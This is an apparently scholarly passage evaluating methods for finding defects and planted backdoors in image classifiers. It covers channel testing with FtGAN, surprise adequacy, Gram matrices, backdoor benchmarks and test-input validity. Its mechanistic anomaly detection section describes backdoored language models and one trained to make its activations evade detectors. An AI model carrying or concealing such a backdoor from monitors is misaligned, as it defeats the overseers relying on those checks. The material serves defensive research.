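| Layer 3, channel 205 | 44.095 | 9 | 0.0270 | 5 | 1,633 |
| Layer 4, channel 324 | 77.953 | 5 | 0.0212 | 8 | 3,677 |

Channel 234, which is linked to swollen strokes, is second on the raw list and fourth on the normalised one. Choi and colleagues do not give the normalisation formula, but the last column suggests it. Five per cent of the pairs among 384 channels is 3,677, so the normalised score appears to be the mean change per pair. For channel 234 that mean is 0.0275, the same as if every pair fell from, for example, 0.90 to 0.8725.

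The figures for layer 3 do not fit this explanation. Their divisor, 1,632, is 5% of the pairs among 256 channels, but a layer with a channel numbered 359 must have more than 256. If layer 3 also has 384 channels, its normalised scores are more than twice what they should be. With the larger divisor, channel 359 drops to 0.0269 and channel 157 to 0.0229, and channel 234 moves up to second place, where it also ranks on the raw list. The apparent error therefore made the method look slightly worse at finding this fault.

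The ranking's usefulness also depends on how the images of high-scoring and low-scoring channels differ. Choi and colleagues illustrate the six highest and six lowest channels with seven digits each. The network's answer changed on 7 of the 42 images from the high-scoring channels and on 2 of the 42 from the low-scoring ones. If nine changes fell at random among 84 images, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in six, so these examples alone are weak evidence of a difference.

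The total also covers the whole layer, so most of it may come from pairs that do not include the tested channel. Each channel in a layer of 384 belongs to 383 pairs, of which on average only about 19 are among the top 3,677. A high score can therefore mean that the edited images disturb relations among other channels. Splitting the total into pairs with and without the tested channel would show how much of the disturbance involves that channel directly.

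### How intensity factors affect the correlations

The score's main weakness is that Pearson correlation does not depend on scale, although channel testing is meant to reveal what happens at extreme levels. If FtGAN triples a channel's intensity on every image and the other channels don't change, every correlation stays the same. The unexpectedness score is then zero, even if the network now gives the same wrong answer for every image.

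The opposite problem arises if the tester mixes images with different intensity factors. Suppose that channel A has a mean intensity of 10 and a standard deviation of 3 on the seed images, and a correlation of 0.90 with channel B. The tester draws a factor for each image at random, with every value from 0.33 to 3 equally likely, and FtGAN multiplies A by it without changing B. The average factor is 1.665 and the average squared factor is 3.366. The average squared intensity is 10² + 3² = 109, so

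```
variance of scaled A  =  3.366 × 109  −  (1.665 × 10)²  ≈  89.7
standard deviation    ≈  9.47

new correlation       =  0.90 × (1.665 × 3) / 9.47  ≈  0.47
```

The correlation has almost halved although the network has no defect. The random factors add so much variation to A that its original relation with B accounts for only a small part of the total.

If B instead rises and falls by the same factor as A, the correlation goes up. Assuming B has the same mean and standard deviation as A, a correlation of 0.90 becomes 0.97 and one of 0.50 becomes 0.83. Both kinds of change add to the score. A real test would fall between the two cases, because FtGAN's channel intensity loss limits changes in the other channels but doesn't prevent them completely.

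If a channel had 19 strong partners and each of those correlations fell by 0.43, its raw score would rise by about 8. If all 383 of its pairs were among the top 5%, the same fall would add 165, more than the published score of channel 234. Mixed factors could therefore explain very little of a score or nearly all of it, and channels with many strong partners would rank higher for reasons unrelated to faults.

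Choi and colleagues do not say whether they pooled images with different factors or scored each factor separately. The effect does not always seem to be large. For the four unrecognisable channels in the face network, the correlations barely changed even though intensity varied as requested. This could be because the researchers did not pool images with different factors, or because these channels correlate strongly with few others.

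Scoring each factor separately would resolve this, since a constant factor cannot lower a correlation by itself. The tester should include a factor of 1, at which FtGAN is meant to leave the image unchanged. Any score at that factor comes from imperfections in the generator or from differences between the seeds and the training images, so the tester could use it as a baseline for the other factors. Running the same procedure on a network trained with correct labels would also show how high scores get without a planted defect. The tester would have to compare whole sets of scores, because channel numbers do not correspond between separately trained networks.

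### Surprise adequacy

The unexpectedness score relies on a correlation across many images, so it can rank channels and classes but not single images. Other detectors compare one input at a time with the training data, which also avoids the problem of mixed factors. The best known in software testing is surprise adequacy, which *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy* (Kim, Feldt and Yoo, 2018) proposed as an alternative to counting active neurons. The vulnerability score of Huang and colleagues, by contrast, does not use the training data.

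Surprise adequacy starts from the activation trace, the list of values that a chosen set of neurons takes for one input. The likelihood-based version estimates how densely the traces of training images cluster around the new trace and takes the negative logarithm of that density, so an input in an empty region gets a high score. The distance-based version is a ratio:

```
distance-based surprise = a / b

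a = distance from the new trace to the nearest training trace of the same class
b = distance from that training trace to the nearest trace of any other class
```

If a is 2 and b is 8, the surprise is 0.25. If a rises to 6 and b stays at 8, the surprise rises to 0.75, because the input lies further from its own class relative to the gap between classes. This version does not work for tasks without classes, such as predicting a steering angle.

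Kim, Feldt and Yoo tested whether surprise distinguishes adversarial examples from ordinary test images. They measured this by the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial image gets a higher surprise score than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so guessing gives 0.5. With the distance-based version of surprise, computed from all neurons, the AUROC was 0.97 to 0.99 for five attacks on an MNIST classifier, but 0.72 to 0.93 on CIFAR-10.

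The results depended heavily on the layer. On CIFAR-10, likelihood-based surprise in one late pooling layer detected one attack with an AUROC of 0.998 but a closely related attack with an AUROC of only 0.52. In the last hidden layer of the MNIST network, the AUROC for another attack was 0.38, so the adversarial images usually looked less surprising than ordinary ones. A tester who does not know what kind of fault to expect therefore cannot be sure which layer to use.

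Later researchers added a version based on the Mahalanobis distance, as *MetaSel* (2025) describes. This distance accounts for how much each value normally varies and how the values vary together, which makes it the closest single-input counterpart to the unexpectedness score. It responds to extreme levels as well as to broken relations between channels. For example, if two channels have a correlation of 0.90, an image that raises both by one standard deviation has a distance of about 1.0. An image that raises the first and lowers the second by the same amount has a distance of about 4.5, because it breaks the usual relation. An image that raises both by five standard deviations keeps the relation but still has a distance of about 5.1.

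Surprise is less useful for predicting ordinary mistakes. *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared methods for deciding which unlabelled inputs to check first. Its measure is about 50 for a random order and higher when the misclassified inputs come early. On unaltered test data from six datasets, the surprise-based methods scored between 49 and 61, while the uncertainty-based DeepGini scored between 77 and 91.

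This comparison was not entirely fair to surprise adequacy, because Li and colleagues converted the surprise values into coverage and favoured inputs that added coverage, rather than simply putting the most surprising inputs first. Their own method uses a related idea more directly, combining uncertainty between classes with a measure of how sparsely training images of the predicted class surround the input. It ranked first in 14 of 18 settings. On a mixture of normal and adversarial images of house numbers, it scored 65.8, compared with 50.3 for DeepGini. Distance from the training data may therefore help most on inputs where the network is confident and wrong, which is also how a network with a planted defect behaves.

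The per-class versions of surprise adequacy may miss faults learned from bad labels, because they compare an input with training images of the class that the network predicts. When the swollen-digit network answers "0" to a swollen 2, they compare it with images labelled "0", which include many swollen digits in this network's training data, so the swollen 2 would look quite normal. The unexpectedness score should avoid this problem if the tester groups generated images by the seed's true class, because it then compares the swollen 2 with images labelled "2", none of which are swollen.

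### Gram matrices

Relations between channels can also be measured within a single image. A Gram matrix is a table with an entry for every pair of feature maps in a layer. Each entry is the sum, over all positions, of the product of the two maps' values, so it is high when both channels are active at the same places. If one map has the values 19, 25, 37 and 43 from the earlier toy example and another has 1, 0, 0 and 1, their entry is 19 + 43 = 62.

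Sastry and Oore used these matrices to recognise unfamiliar inputs in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Examples with In-distribution Examples and Gram Matrices* (2019). The procedure, which *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection* (2021) summarises, has these steps:

1. For every class, record the lowest and highest value of each Gram entry on the training data.
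2. Run the network on the new image and look up the ranges for the class it predicts.
3. Measure how far each entry lies outside its range, and add up these deviations layer by layer.
4. Normalise the layers' totals, combine them, and flag the image if the result exceeds a threshold that 95% of familiar images stay below.

If the entry of 62 has a range of 40 to 90 on the training data, it contributes nothing. If an edit triples every value of the first map, the entry becomes 186, which is 96 above its range. The unexpectedness score would miss this change if it occurred on every image. The method can also give the strongest activations more weight by using higher-order matrices, which raise the activations to a power before multiplying them and take the corresponding root at the end.

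The procedure needs no examples of unfamiliar inputs, so it is useful when nobody knows what to look for. *A semi-supervised Machine Learning search for never-seen Gravitational-Wave sources* (2020) uses a simplified version for that reason, with first-order matrices from only some of the layers. The procedure's main limitation is that ranges are poor at detecting small differences. Sastry and Oore report that the ranges work very well for inputs far from the training data but poorly for fine distinctions, such as telling CIFAR-10 images from CIFAR-100 ones. A face with slightly paler skin would probably be similarly hard to flag. A few mislabelled training images could also widen the ranges enough to hide the fault those images caused, since the lowest and highest values depend on the most extreme images in the class.

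### Mechanistic anomaly detection

Language model safety researchers have been working on a more general version of the same problem. A network may reach an acceptable-looking answer through an unusual internal process, such as a backdoor. Mechanistic anomaly detection aims to flag these cases without first identifying the process. The detector gets trusted examples on which the network works normally, and checks whether a new input produces the same kind of computation.

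*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), by Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, describes an early version of this approach. It uses language models that answer questions correctly when the prompt mentions Alice but follow a faulty rule when it mentions Bob. The detector learned the normal range of internal features from easy questions that mentioned Alice, then used the Mahalanobis distance to distinguish hard questions that mentioned Bob from hard questions that mentioned Alice.

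Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, suspected that detectors could succeed merely by noticing the unfamiliar name. They replaced Alice and Bob with 16 names each and used different names in the trusted and test sets. Detection became harder on most tasks, often much harder. Similarly, a detector could flag FtGAN's images for traces of the generator instead of a fault in the target network. Running the detector on images generated with a factor of 1 would check for this.

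Johnston and colleagues tried many combinations of features and scores on two models with seven to eight billion parameters. On arithmetic questions, the best detectors reached an AUROC of nearly 1. On five other tasks, the average AUROC for one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, was between 0.42 and 0.53, no better than guessing. This is partly because the model had not properly learned the faulty rule on three of these tasks, so there was little to detect. But detection also failed on the other two, where the model had learned the rule. No detector worked across both models and all tasks.

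Changing the formula made surprisingly little difference. Across tasks and layers, the success of the Mahalanobis distance had a correlation of 0.97 with that of a method based on local density, and 0.99 with that of a method that counted newly active features. Detectors that use activations apparently make much the same distinctions. In channel testing, replacing pairwise correlations with a more refined statistic of the same activations may therefore help less than expected, although this evidence comes from language models.

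Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, use the network's losses instead of its activations. They make many small random changes to the network's weights and, after each one, measure the loss on the trusted examples and on the new input. For the new input, they use the original network's answer as the label. If two inputs rely on the same internal process, changes that damage it should raise the loss on both, but an input that uses a backdoor should respond differently. The detection score is the correlation between the new input's losses and those of the trusted examples, and a low correlation is suspicious. Like the unexpectedness score, this method detects unusual correlations, but it computes them over altered copies of the network instead of over images, so it can be applied to a single input.

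Keenan and colleagues tested each defence on 25 combinations of image dataset and backdoor, measuring how much it reduced the attack's success and how much it harmed normal accuracy. Their rating is 1 for a perfect defence and 0.5 for one with no effect. When 5% of the training images carried the trigger, the best version that judges each input separately averaged 0.93, and the best existing method averaged 0.83. When only 0.1% of the images carried it, the averages were 0.63 and 0.59. Keenan and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the highest rating. A developer without known examples of the backdoor could not do this, so ratings in practice would probably be lower.

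The advantage was largest on language models. For a backdoor that activates when a user's biography implies that they are a software engineer, the new method's AUROC was 0.98, compared with 0.76 for the best of four activation-based detectors. In another test, a model had been trained to make its activations on triggered and normal inputs look alike. The new method still reached 1.00, compared with 0.91 for the best alternative. An attacker could presumably hide a backdoor from the unexpectedness score in the same way, since channel intensities are sums of activations. This is less of a concern for accidental defects, because nobody has trained the network to hide them.

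The method needs gradients and repeated runs of the network, whereas most activation-based detectors need a single run per input. Keenan and colleagues therefore suggest first using a detector that needs less computation, then theirs for confirmation. The method also requires examples on which the network's internal processing can be trusted, as well as its answers. If the original training set might contain wrong labels, a developer would have to check a small set of examples by hand instead. Some errors in that set are tolerable, since performance declined gradually when up to 5% of the trusted examples contained the same trigger.

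Mechanistic anomaly detection also flags inputs rather than channels. A tester could combine it with FtGAN by generating images for each selected channel and averaging their anomaly scores. Including images with different intensity factors wouldn't distort the average, because each image would be scored separately.

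## How well the tests find planted and real defects

Choi and colleagues tested the whole procedure, from selecting channels to inspecting images, on six networks in which they had planted a defect. They also applied it to a driving network and a facial-attribute detector, neither of which contained a planted defect. Experimenters who plant a defect can recognise a success because they know what there is to find, but with a natural defect they also have to show that the network's answer is wrong.

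### Six corrupted networks

All six networks learned a false rule from wrong labels. Two were AlexNet digit classifiers trained on MNIST and Morpho-MNIST, a collection of MNIST digits whose shapes a program has altered. The altered digits had thickened strokes for one network and swollen strokes for the other, and all were labelled "0". The other four were face recognisers trained on VGG Face, a collection of photographs sorted by identity. One VGG-16 and one ResNet-50 had the green-hair fault, and another of each had the pale-skin fault.

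For each network, Choi and colleagues ranked the selected channels by unexpectedness score, examined the images from the top five and reported one channel as the most defective. The table gives that channel's rank and the rate at which its images were misclassified, with the range of intensity factors in brackets:

| Network | Planted rule | Rank of reported channel | Narrowest range | Second range | Third range | Widest range |
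|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet-TH | Thickened digit is "0" | 2 of 20 | 31.8% (0.9–2) | 67.8% (0.7–3) | 84.8% (0.5–4) | 89.0% (0.4–4.5) |
| AlexNet-SW | Swollen digit is "0" | 4 of 20 | 16.8% (0.9–2) | 56.2% (0.7–3) | 85.2% (0.5–4) | 90.2% (0.4–4.5) |
| VGG-hair | Green hair is one person | 3 of 40 | 56.7% (0.9–2) | 80.4% (0.7–3) | 87.4% (0.5–4) | 89.4% (0.4–4.5) |
| VGG-skin | Pale skin is one person | 3 of 40 | 7.3% (1–4) | 24.7% (1–5) | 59.9% (1–6) | 88.8% (1–8) |
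| ResNet-hair | Green hair is one person | 2 of 60 | 19.29% (1–1.5) | 25.65% (1–2.5) | 33.73% (1–4) | 43.93% (1–6) |
| ResNet-skin | Pale skin is one person | 1 of 60 | 17.58% (1–1.5) | 30.61% (1–2.5) | 44.85% (1–4) | 56.77% (1–6) |

The two AlexNets misclassified 98% and 99% of real thickened and swollen digits. FtGAN's images produce error rates close to those when the range of factors is widest, although Choi and colleagues describe the swelling in them as subtle. In VGG-skin, the error rate rises from 7.3% to 88.8% as the highest factor goes from 4 to 8, so a tester who stopped at 3, the usual limit in the other experiments, would have seen few errors.

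The percentages are hard to interpret, however. Choi and colleagues describe them as the rate of generated images that the network misclassifies, but this cannot be right if the images are spread evenly over each range of factors. In VGG-skin, images with factors from 1 to 6 would then make up five-sevenths of those with factors from 1 to 8. If the network misclassified 59.9% of them, it would have to misclassify 161% of the rest to reach 88.8% overall. The figures might instead count the seeds for which at least one edited version fails. A wider range would then give each seed more chances to fail, so the rate could rise even if large factors did no more harm than small ones. Or Choi and colleagues may have trained a separate generator for each range.

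The rates also have no baseline. A healthy digit classifier would probably misclassify some digits if FtGAN raised a channel to 4.5 times its normal intensity, and the table does not separate such errors from the planted answer. For VGG-skin, however, Choi and colleagues report that up to 60% of the wrong answers for a single channel named the planted person. A simple control would be to show the same images to a second network trained on correct labels. If the healthy network classifies a digit as 2 and the corrupted one classifies it as 0, the image still shows a 2 and the planted rule is the likely cause of the error. If both networks fail, the edit may have spoiled the image.

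### What the high ranks mean

The reported channels rank high partly because Choi and colleagues examined only the top five channels of each network in detail. The six reported ranks average 2.5, while choosing one of the five at random would give an average of 3.

The ranking works only if low-scoring channels are less defective, and the evidence for this is thin. In VGG-skin, Choi and colleagues saw no bias towards the planted person among the low-scoring channels, but they do not say how many they checked or give any rates. In AlexNet-SW, the illustrated images from the six lowest channels show no noticeable variation, and the two images that changed the network's answer both show a seven that was already hard for the network to classify. But the difference between the lowest channels, with 2 changed answers, and the highest, with 7, could easily be due to chance. Choi and colleagues had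 already trained a generator for every selected channel, so they could have measured the misclassification rate for all of them and compared it with the ranking.

Finding the fault in all six networks is more informative than the ranks, because the selection had to include a suitable channel each time. Six is still a small sample, since a method that worked only 61% of the time would have about a 5% chance of succeeding six times in a row. The trials are also not independent, because two network designs share the same pair of facial attributes. The inspectors knew what they had planted, and people who expect swollen strokes will notice them sooner than people who are looking for any fault.

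The false rules may also have been unusually common in the training data. If Morpho-MNIST supplied as many digits as MNIST, half of each digit classifier's training images had altered strokes. A careless annotator would mislabel far fewer images, so FtGAN would have fewer examples from which to learn the attribute, and the network might not have a channel that responds to it.

### Comparison with other attacks

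Three attacks besides TensorFuzz also missed the planted rules in the face recognisers. One, a semantic adversarial attack, changes labelled facial attributes until the network makes a mistake. In these tests, it changed a few attributes inconsistently. The other two look for the smallest pixel change that causes an error. None of them produced faces that the networks identified as the planted person, and Choi and colleagues conclude that these methods found only ordinary adversarial examples.

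This distinction is useful because a face recogniser can fail in many ways, and most failures give no information about a particular false rule. But nothing in the attacks steered them toward the planted person over anyone else. A tester could run a targeted attack for each identity and see which is easiest to force. Backdoor detectors such as ABS and Neural Cleanse search for a suspicious answer in roughly this way, and they would have been a more demanding comparison.

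Choi and colleagues also applied Grad-CAM, which highlights the parts of an image that contributed most to the network's answer. The highlighted parts included green hair and green eyes in VGG-hair's failures, and covered much of the face in VGG-skin's. This supports the conclusion that FtGAN's edits caused the wrong answers. The green eyes also suggest that the "green hair" edit changed more than hair.

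### An independent benchmark

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) tested 16 highlighting tools like Grad-CAM on images that contained a known trigger. Most of the tools did not reliably locate the trigger better than a simple edge detector.

That test was part of a benchmark for tools that help people find faults. Casper and colleagues planted 12 backdoors, which they call trojans, in a ResNet-50 that sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. The backdoors are of three types:

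| Type | Trigger | Example | How often the trigger works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | A small picture pasted into the image | A smiley emoji makes the network answer "bullfrog" | 92.0% to 98.0% |
| Style | The whole image redrawn in a certain texture | Elephant skin makes it answer "ice cream" | 82.0% to 100% |
| Natural feature | An object that is really in the photograph | A fork makes it answer "cicada" | 30.8% to 42.8% |

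They altered about one training image in 3,000 for each patch or style backdoor and relabelled about one in 1,500 for each natural feature. The network's accuracy on clean images fell by 2.9 percentage points. The natural-feature backdoors most resemble the green-hair fault, because in both the training photographs are genuine and only their labels are wrong.

Casper and colleagues then applied nine feature-synthesis tools, which generate images meant to reveal what triggers a given answer. Each tool produced ten pictures per backdoor, and 100 people tried to pick the true trigger from eight options, where guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time. With pictures from any single tool, people were right no more than half the time on average, and they did only slightly better with the pictures from all nine together.

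One approach closely resembles channel testing. For each backdoor, Casper and colleagues doubled the activation of each neuron in the network's second-to-last layer, one at a time. They selected the ten neurons that most raised the score of the backdoor's target class and generated images that activate those neurons. These images helped people less than images generated directly for the target class. Casper and colleagues suggest that a network usually recognises a trigger through several neurons, and that images generated for individual neurons show many features unrelated to the trigger. Channels could have the same problem, although FtGAN has the advantage that it gradually changes a familiar image instead of generating one from scratch.

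None of the tools in the benchmark helped people find the style backdoors. FtGAN, which was not tested, might do better because many of its edits change colour and texture across an image. But it learns from training images, and at a rate of one in 3,000, each style would appear in only about 400 of ImageNet's 1.2 million training images. A generator could easily fail to learn something so rare.

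The people in this benchmark had an easier task than a developer in some respects, because they chose from eight options and the tools were given the answer each backdoor produced. Casper and colleagues add that a planted backdoor tends to create an unusually strong link between trigger and answer, so natural faults may be harder to find. They also caution that 12 backdoors and one form of survey are a narrow basis for judging a tool. Success rates from planted defects, including those of Choi and colleagues, may therefore overstate how well a method finds natural defects.

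The benchmark also tested whether software could replace the human judges. CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, chose the right trigger less often than people did. Newer models may do better, but until someone tests them, this result is a reason to keep people in the last step of channel testing.

### Finding secret backdoors

*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports on a contest that used the same network. Entrants first tried to beat the previous best result, in which people identified 49% of the triggers. A team led by Yun set a new record by training an image generator to produce patches that reveal the triggers. At least one method could now find each of the patch and natural-feature triggers, but still no entry could find the style triggers.

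In the second challenge, entrants had to identify, by any method, four natural-feature triggers that the organisers had kept secret. This is close to the blind test that Choi and colleagues' experiments lack, although the entrants knew that four triggers had been planted. The triggers were a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant, and they worked on only 17.6% to 40.0% of images. Of the five entries, two identified all four, two identified three, and one identified only the spoon.

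Both of the fully successful entries compared the corrupted network with a healthy one. Nicolson's entry, TextCAVs, measured how sensitive each network was to a long list of named concepts and kept those that affected only the corrupted network. Yun's team compared which classes each network confused. Their success supports using a healthy network as a control in channel testing too. But outside an experiment, a developer may not have a healthy network, because the same wrong labels could affect every network trained on the data.

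The two entries that found three triggers took opposite approaches to realism. Tagade and Rumbelow placed few constraints on their images, to avoid pictures that look sensible but do not reflect what the network has learned. Moore and colleagues refined theirs with a diffusion model and produced the most realistic pictures in the contest. FtGAN is closer to Moore and colleagues' approach because its adversarial loss favours realistic images. The contest gives no reason to think either approach is better for identifying faults.

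Few other competitions have asked entrants to identify a trigger in an image classifier. *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (2026) lists several contests on backdoors. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology organised the longest-running one, TrojAI, which set 27 tasks between 2020 and 2024 on detecting backdoors and reducing their effects. A 2023 contest asked entrants to repair image classifiers. A 2025 contest asked them to identify triggers, but in networks that forecast time series.

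Experimenters can also plant faults other than backdoors and wrong labels. Mutation analysis automatically creates many faulty versions of a network by changing how it is built or trained. *TOPOMAP* (De Vita, Humbatova and Tonella, 2026) used DeepCrime, a tool that offers 24 kinds of change drawn from studies of real faults in deep-learning software. The paper's own method groups test inputs using only features of the inputs, not the network's internal activations. Choosing 9% of the inputs from suitable groups gave a 100% probability of exposing a planted fault, compared with 65% for the same number of inputs chosen at random. A high detection rate on planted faults is therefore hard to interpret without a random baseline. Running FtGAN on such faults would show whether channel tests can find anything other than wrong labels.

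### A driving network

To look for natural defects, Choi and colleagues tested a public network with eight convolutional and two fully connected layers, which steers a car in the CARLA driving simulator. They generated images as before and drew the network's steering decision on each as an arrow. The network steered wrongly on some images in which FtGAN had worn away the centre line or changed the road's texture or colour tone. The channels behind the recognisable changes generally had high unexpectedness scores.

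In most of these cases, the correct output should not have changed. For example, the road follows the same path when its centre line is worn, so a driver should steer much as before. This reasoning fails if the edit also blurs the edge of the road or removes a line the driver needs to choose a lane, but a person can check for that by looking at the image.

It is harder to tell how serious the errors are, because Choi and colleagues give no error rate and do not say how far the steering had to deviate to count as wrong. A small deviation in one image may be harmless, since the network receives a new image a moment later and can correct the car's course. A tester could settle this by wearing away the line on the simulated road itself and letting the network drive along it. If the car left its lane, that would confirm the fault without relying on FtGAN's images. Choi and colleagues report no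 such drive, so their result only identifies conditions to investigate.

### A network for facial attributes

The second natural test used the AlexNet that detects attributes of faces in CelebA. Several edits changed the network's answers about attributes they were not obviously meant to affect. Whether each new answer is wrong depends on what the edited face looks like to a person:

| Channel | Change in the network's answers | Is the new answer wrong? |
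|---|---|---|
| Hair colour | Some people with pale skin no longer count as pale, although their skin hardly changed | Probably, since hair colour is not part of the attribute |
| Face colour | Pale faces turn pinkish, and some young people no longer count as young | Probably, if the face looks no older to a person |
| Mask-like pattern | Answers about pale skin, youth and brown hair change | Unclear, because the pattern may obscure the relevant features |
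| Age | Some faces change from "not male" to "male" | Unclear, because only gender-neutral faces were affected |

The hair-colour case is the most convincing, because Choi and colleagues found that the skin changed little or not at all. The network probably learned from photographs in which certain hair colours and pale skin often appear together, and uses one as evidence for the other. If so, no one planted the rule, and all the labels could be correct. Some doubt remains, because pale skin is a matter of judgement and darker hair can make the same skin look paler to people too.

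The same observation can also count against the generator. Weissl, Riccio and colleagues (2026), in *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation*, tested a CelebA network that predicts 40 attributes. Their method tries to change the network's answer for one attribute, and they use an escape ratio to measure how many of the others change as well:

```
                    sum over the other attributes of the share
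                    of images on which that attribute's answer changes
escape ratio  =  --------------------------------------------------------
                    number of other attributes
```

If an edit to one attribute changes the network's predictions for 3 of the 39 other attributes, the escape ratio for that image is 3/39, or about 8%. Weissl and colleagues treat a high ratio as a sign that the generator has poor control over its edits, while Choi and colleagues treat similar changes as signs of a defect in the target network. Either explanation can be right. To find out which, people would have to label the edited faces for the attributes whose predictions changed. For example, if the network no longer predicts pale skin but people still see it, the network is wrong, and if people agree with the network, the generator changed more than it should have.

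### Valid images and preserved labels

Similar problems affect every method that generates test images. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) defines a valid input as one to which a human expert can confidently assign a label from the network's domain. A picture of a car is invalid for a network that classifies animals, although the network will still name an animal. A valid image need not be realistic, since a crude drawing of a dog may still be recognisable. It also need not keep its original label. If an edit turns a 7 into a clear 1, the image is valid, and a network that answers "1" is correct.

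The distinction is especially important in face recognition, because FtGAN can produce a valid face that no longer looks like the same person. This is largely not a problem for the planted defects when all the wrong answers are the same person, because many edited faces are unlikely to really resemble one individual. This reasoning does not apply to errors spread over many identities.

Riccio and Tonella had 220 people judge images from five test generators on three classification tasks. Automatic checks accepted 84% of the images and agreed with people 78% of the time, but some images no longer matched their original labels. The checks use a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and rebuild images like those in the training data, and reject any image it rebuilds badly. This would be a poor filter for channel testing, which looks for unusual images on purpose. Riccio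 and Tonella found that such checks can reject simple images that people still recognise but that differ from the original data, which could include a digit with unusually thick strokes.

Validity is often lower among the images that matter most, the ones the network gets wrong. *DILLEMA* (2025) presents a tool that edits photographs using language and diffusion models. People found that only 1 of 300 randomly chosen edited images had lost its label, but among the images the network misclassified, they judged only 82.7% valid.

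The drop arises because images whose true label has changed are more likely than good images to be counted as failures. Suppose that a generator makes 1,000 images and changes the true label of 20. The network misclassifies 5% of the 980 good images (49), and its answer differs from the seed's label on 90% of the 20 altered ones (18). Of these 67 apparent failures, 27% are false alarms, although 98% of all the images were good. A tester who checks a random sample of FtGAN's output would miss this problem, but could find it by checking a sample of the failures.

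Recent measurements vary widely. Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, used a GAN to produce images near the boundary between two classes. They varied how far the generator could depart from a typical image:

```
new code  =  average code  +  ψ × (original code − average code)
```

The code is the list of numbers from which the GAN builds an image. With ψ = 1 the code stays as it is, and with ψ = 0.6 it keeps only 60% of its distance from the average. The share of images that people judged valid depended on both ψ and the dataset:

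| Dataset | Valid at ψ = 1 | Valid at ψ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 44% | 80% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 92% | 96% |
| CIFAR-10 | 52% | 68% |

Each percentage appears to rest on about 25 images, so small differences mean little. The improvement on MNIST is large enough to take seriously, but the valid images also became more alike. FtGAN, by contrast, can request intensities far above normal, so its share of valid images may fall as the factor rises. That would inflate the misclassification rates at factors of 6 and 8. The comparison is rough because images near a class boundary are ambiguous by design, while many of FtGAN's images are not.

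*Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators* (Mzoughi, Haj Yahmed and colleagues, 2025) compared four generators on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. One of them, SinVAD, made the ImageNet network fail on 100% of the inputs, so it would have ranked first on failure rate alone. But its images were invalid, and some were black.

Mzoughi and colleagues also report that higher failure rates tended to go with less natural images, but their published figures support this only weakly. Across the 12 combinations of generator and dataset, the correlation between failure rate and the unnaturalness score, LPIPS, is about 0.37, and it drops to about 0.16 without SinVAD's result on ImageNet. On MNIST, AdvGAN had both the highest failure rate (99.1%) and the most natural images. LPIPS measures how different an edited image looks from its original, so a natural-looking photograph in which FtGAN had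 turned brown hair green would still be scored as less natural.

Guo and colleagues' survey of coverage-guided testing describes several ways to check validity. Researchers measure the distance between edited and original pixels, score naturalness automatically, or inspect the images by hand. Inspection is the most direct but takes time. In *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems*, Ghobari, Amini and colleagues (2025) reduce this work with a classifier that combines several image-comparison measures and learns from selected images labelled by people. This raised accuracy by at least 12.9% on average over the methods they compared it with.

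A smaller effort would also help channel testing. People who do not know the network's answers could label 100 randomly chosen misclassified images for each reported channel, which is enough to estimate the share of genuine failures to within about ten percentage points. If they confirmed the seed's label on 80% of AlexNet-SW's failures in the widest range, its failure rate would fall from 90.2% to about 72%. The same labels would also show whether confirmed failures become more or less common as the intensity factor rises.

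## Whether the defect lies in the flagged channel

Choi and colleagues' experiments support the conclusion that when a network fails on images that raise a channel, those images expose an error. They give much weaker support to the conclusion that the channel causes the error and that a developer should repair it, because FtGAN edits the image, and many other channels change along with the flagged one.

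The planted defects don't show whether the flagged channel was the faulty one either. Choi and colleagues created them by mislabelling training images, and training then adjusted whichever weights reduced the error on those labels. The researchers knew the false rule but not where in the network it had ended up, so they had no known faulty channel to compare with the one they flagged.

### Five channels that lead to one person

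Several channels appear to be involved in the defect in VGG-skin, the face recogniser that identifies any pale face as one particular person. Choi and colleagues examined the five channels with the highest unexpectedness scores. Raising one changed the colour of the nose, another added liver spots, two made the skin paler and one added a grid pattern. For all five, the wrong answers shifted towards the planted person. That person accounted for 20% to 30% of the wrong answers for three of the channels and 60% for one of the pale-skin channels. Choi and colleagues give no figure for the grid channel.

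Even 20% is a strong bias, since errors spread evenly over 100 people would give each person 1%. But at least three explanations fit the numbers. The false rule may depend on several channels together. All five edits may make the face look somewhat paler and so activate a single faulty channel elsewhere. Or every channel may work properly, with the fault in the later layers that turn their output into a name.

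The percentages are also shares of the wrong answers, not of all images. A channel with 400 errors, 25% of which name the planted person, produces 100 such answers, while a channel with 100 errors and a 60% share produces only 60. So the 60% channel, though the clearest sign of the planted rule, is not necessarily the most harmful.

### What the Grad-CAM check shows

Choi and colleagues used Grad-CAM to check that FtGAN's edits caused the wrong answers. Grad-CAM takes the feature maps of one convolutional layer and weights each map by how strongly the score of the chosen answer depends on it. It then adds the weighted maps and keeps the positive values, which gives a heat map of the image regions that supported the answer.

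Adding the channels' contributions together removes the information needed to identify a channel. If the heat map has a value of 10 over a person's green hair, it would look the same whether the flagged channel contributed 9 and the others 1, or the other way round. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui and colleagues, 2026) likewise finds that such methods offer limited insight into what the intermediate stages of a network do.

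The check is also more informative for VGG-hair, where the highlighted hair fits the planted rule, than for VGG-skin, where the heat maps highlighted much of the face. A healthy face recogniser would probably rely on much of the face too. Choi and colleagues illustrate the check with four images from each network, all failures. Heat maps of the matching seed images would have shown whether the edit changed which regions the network relied on.

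### Swapping one channel between two images

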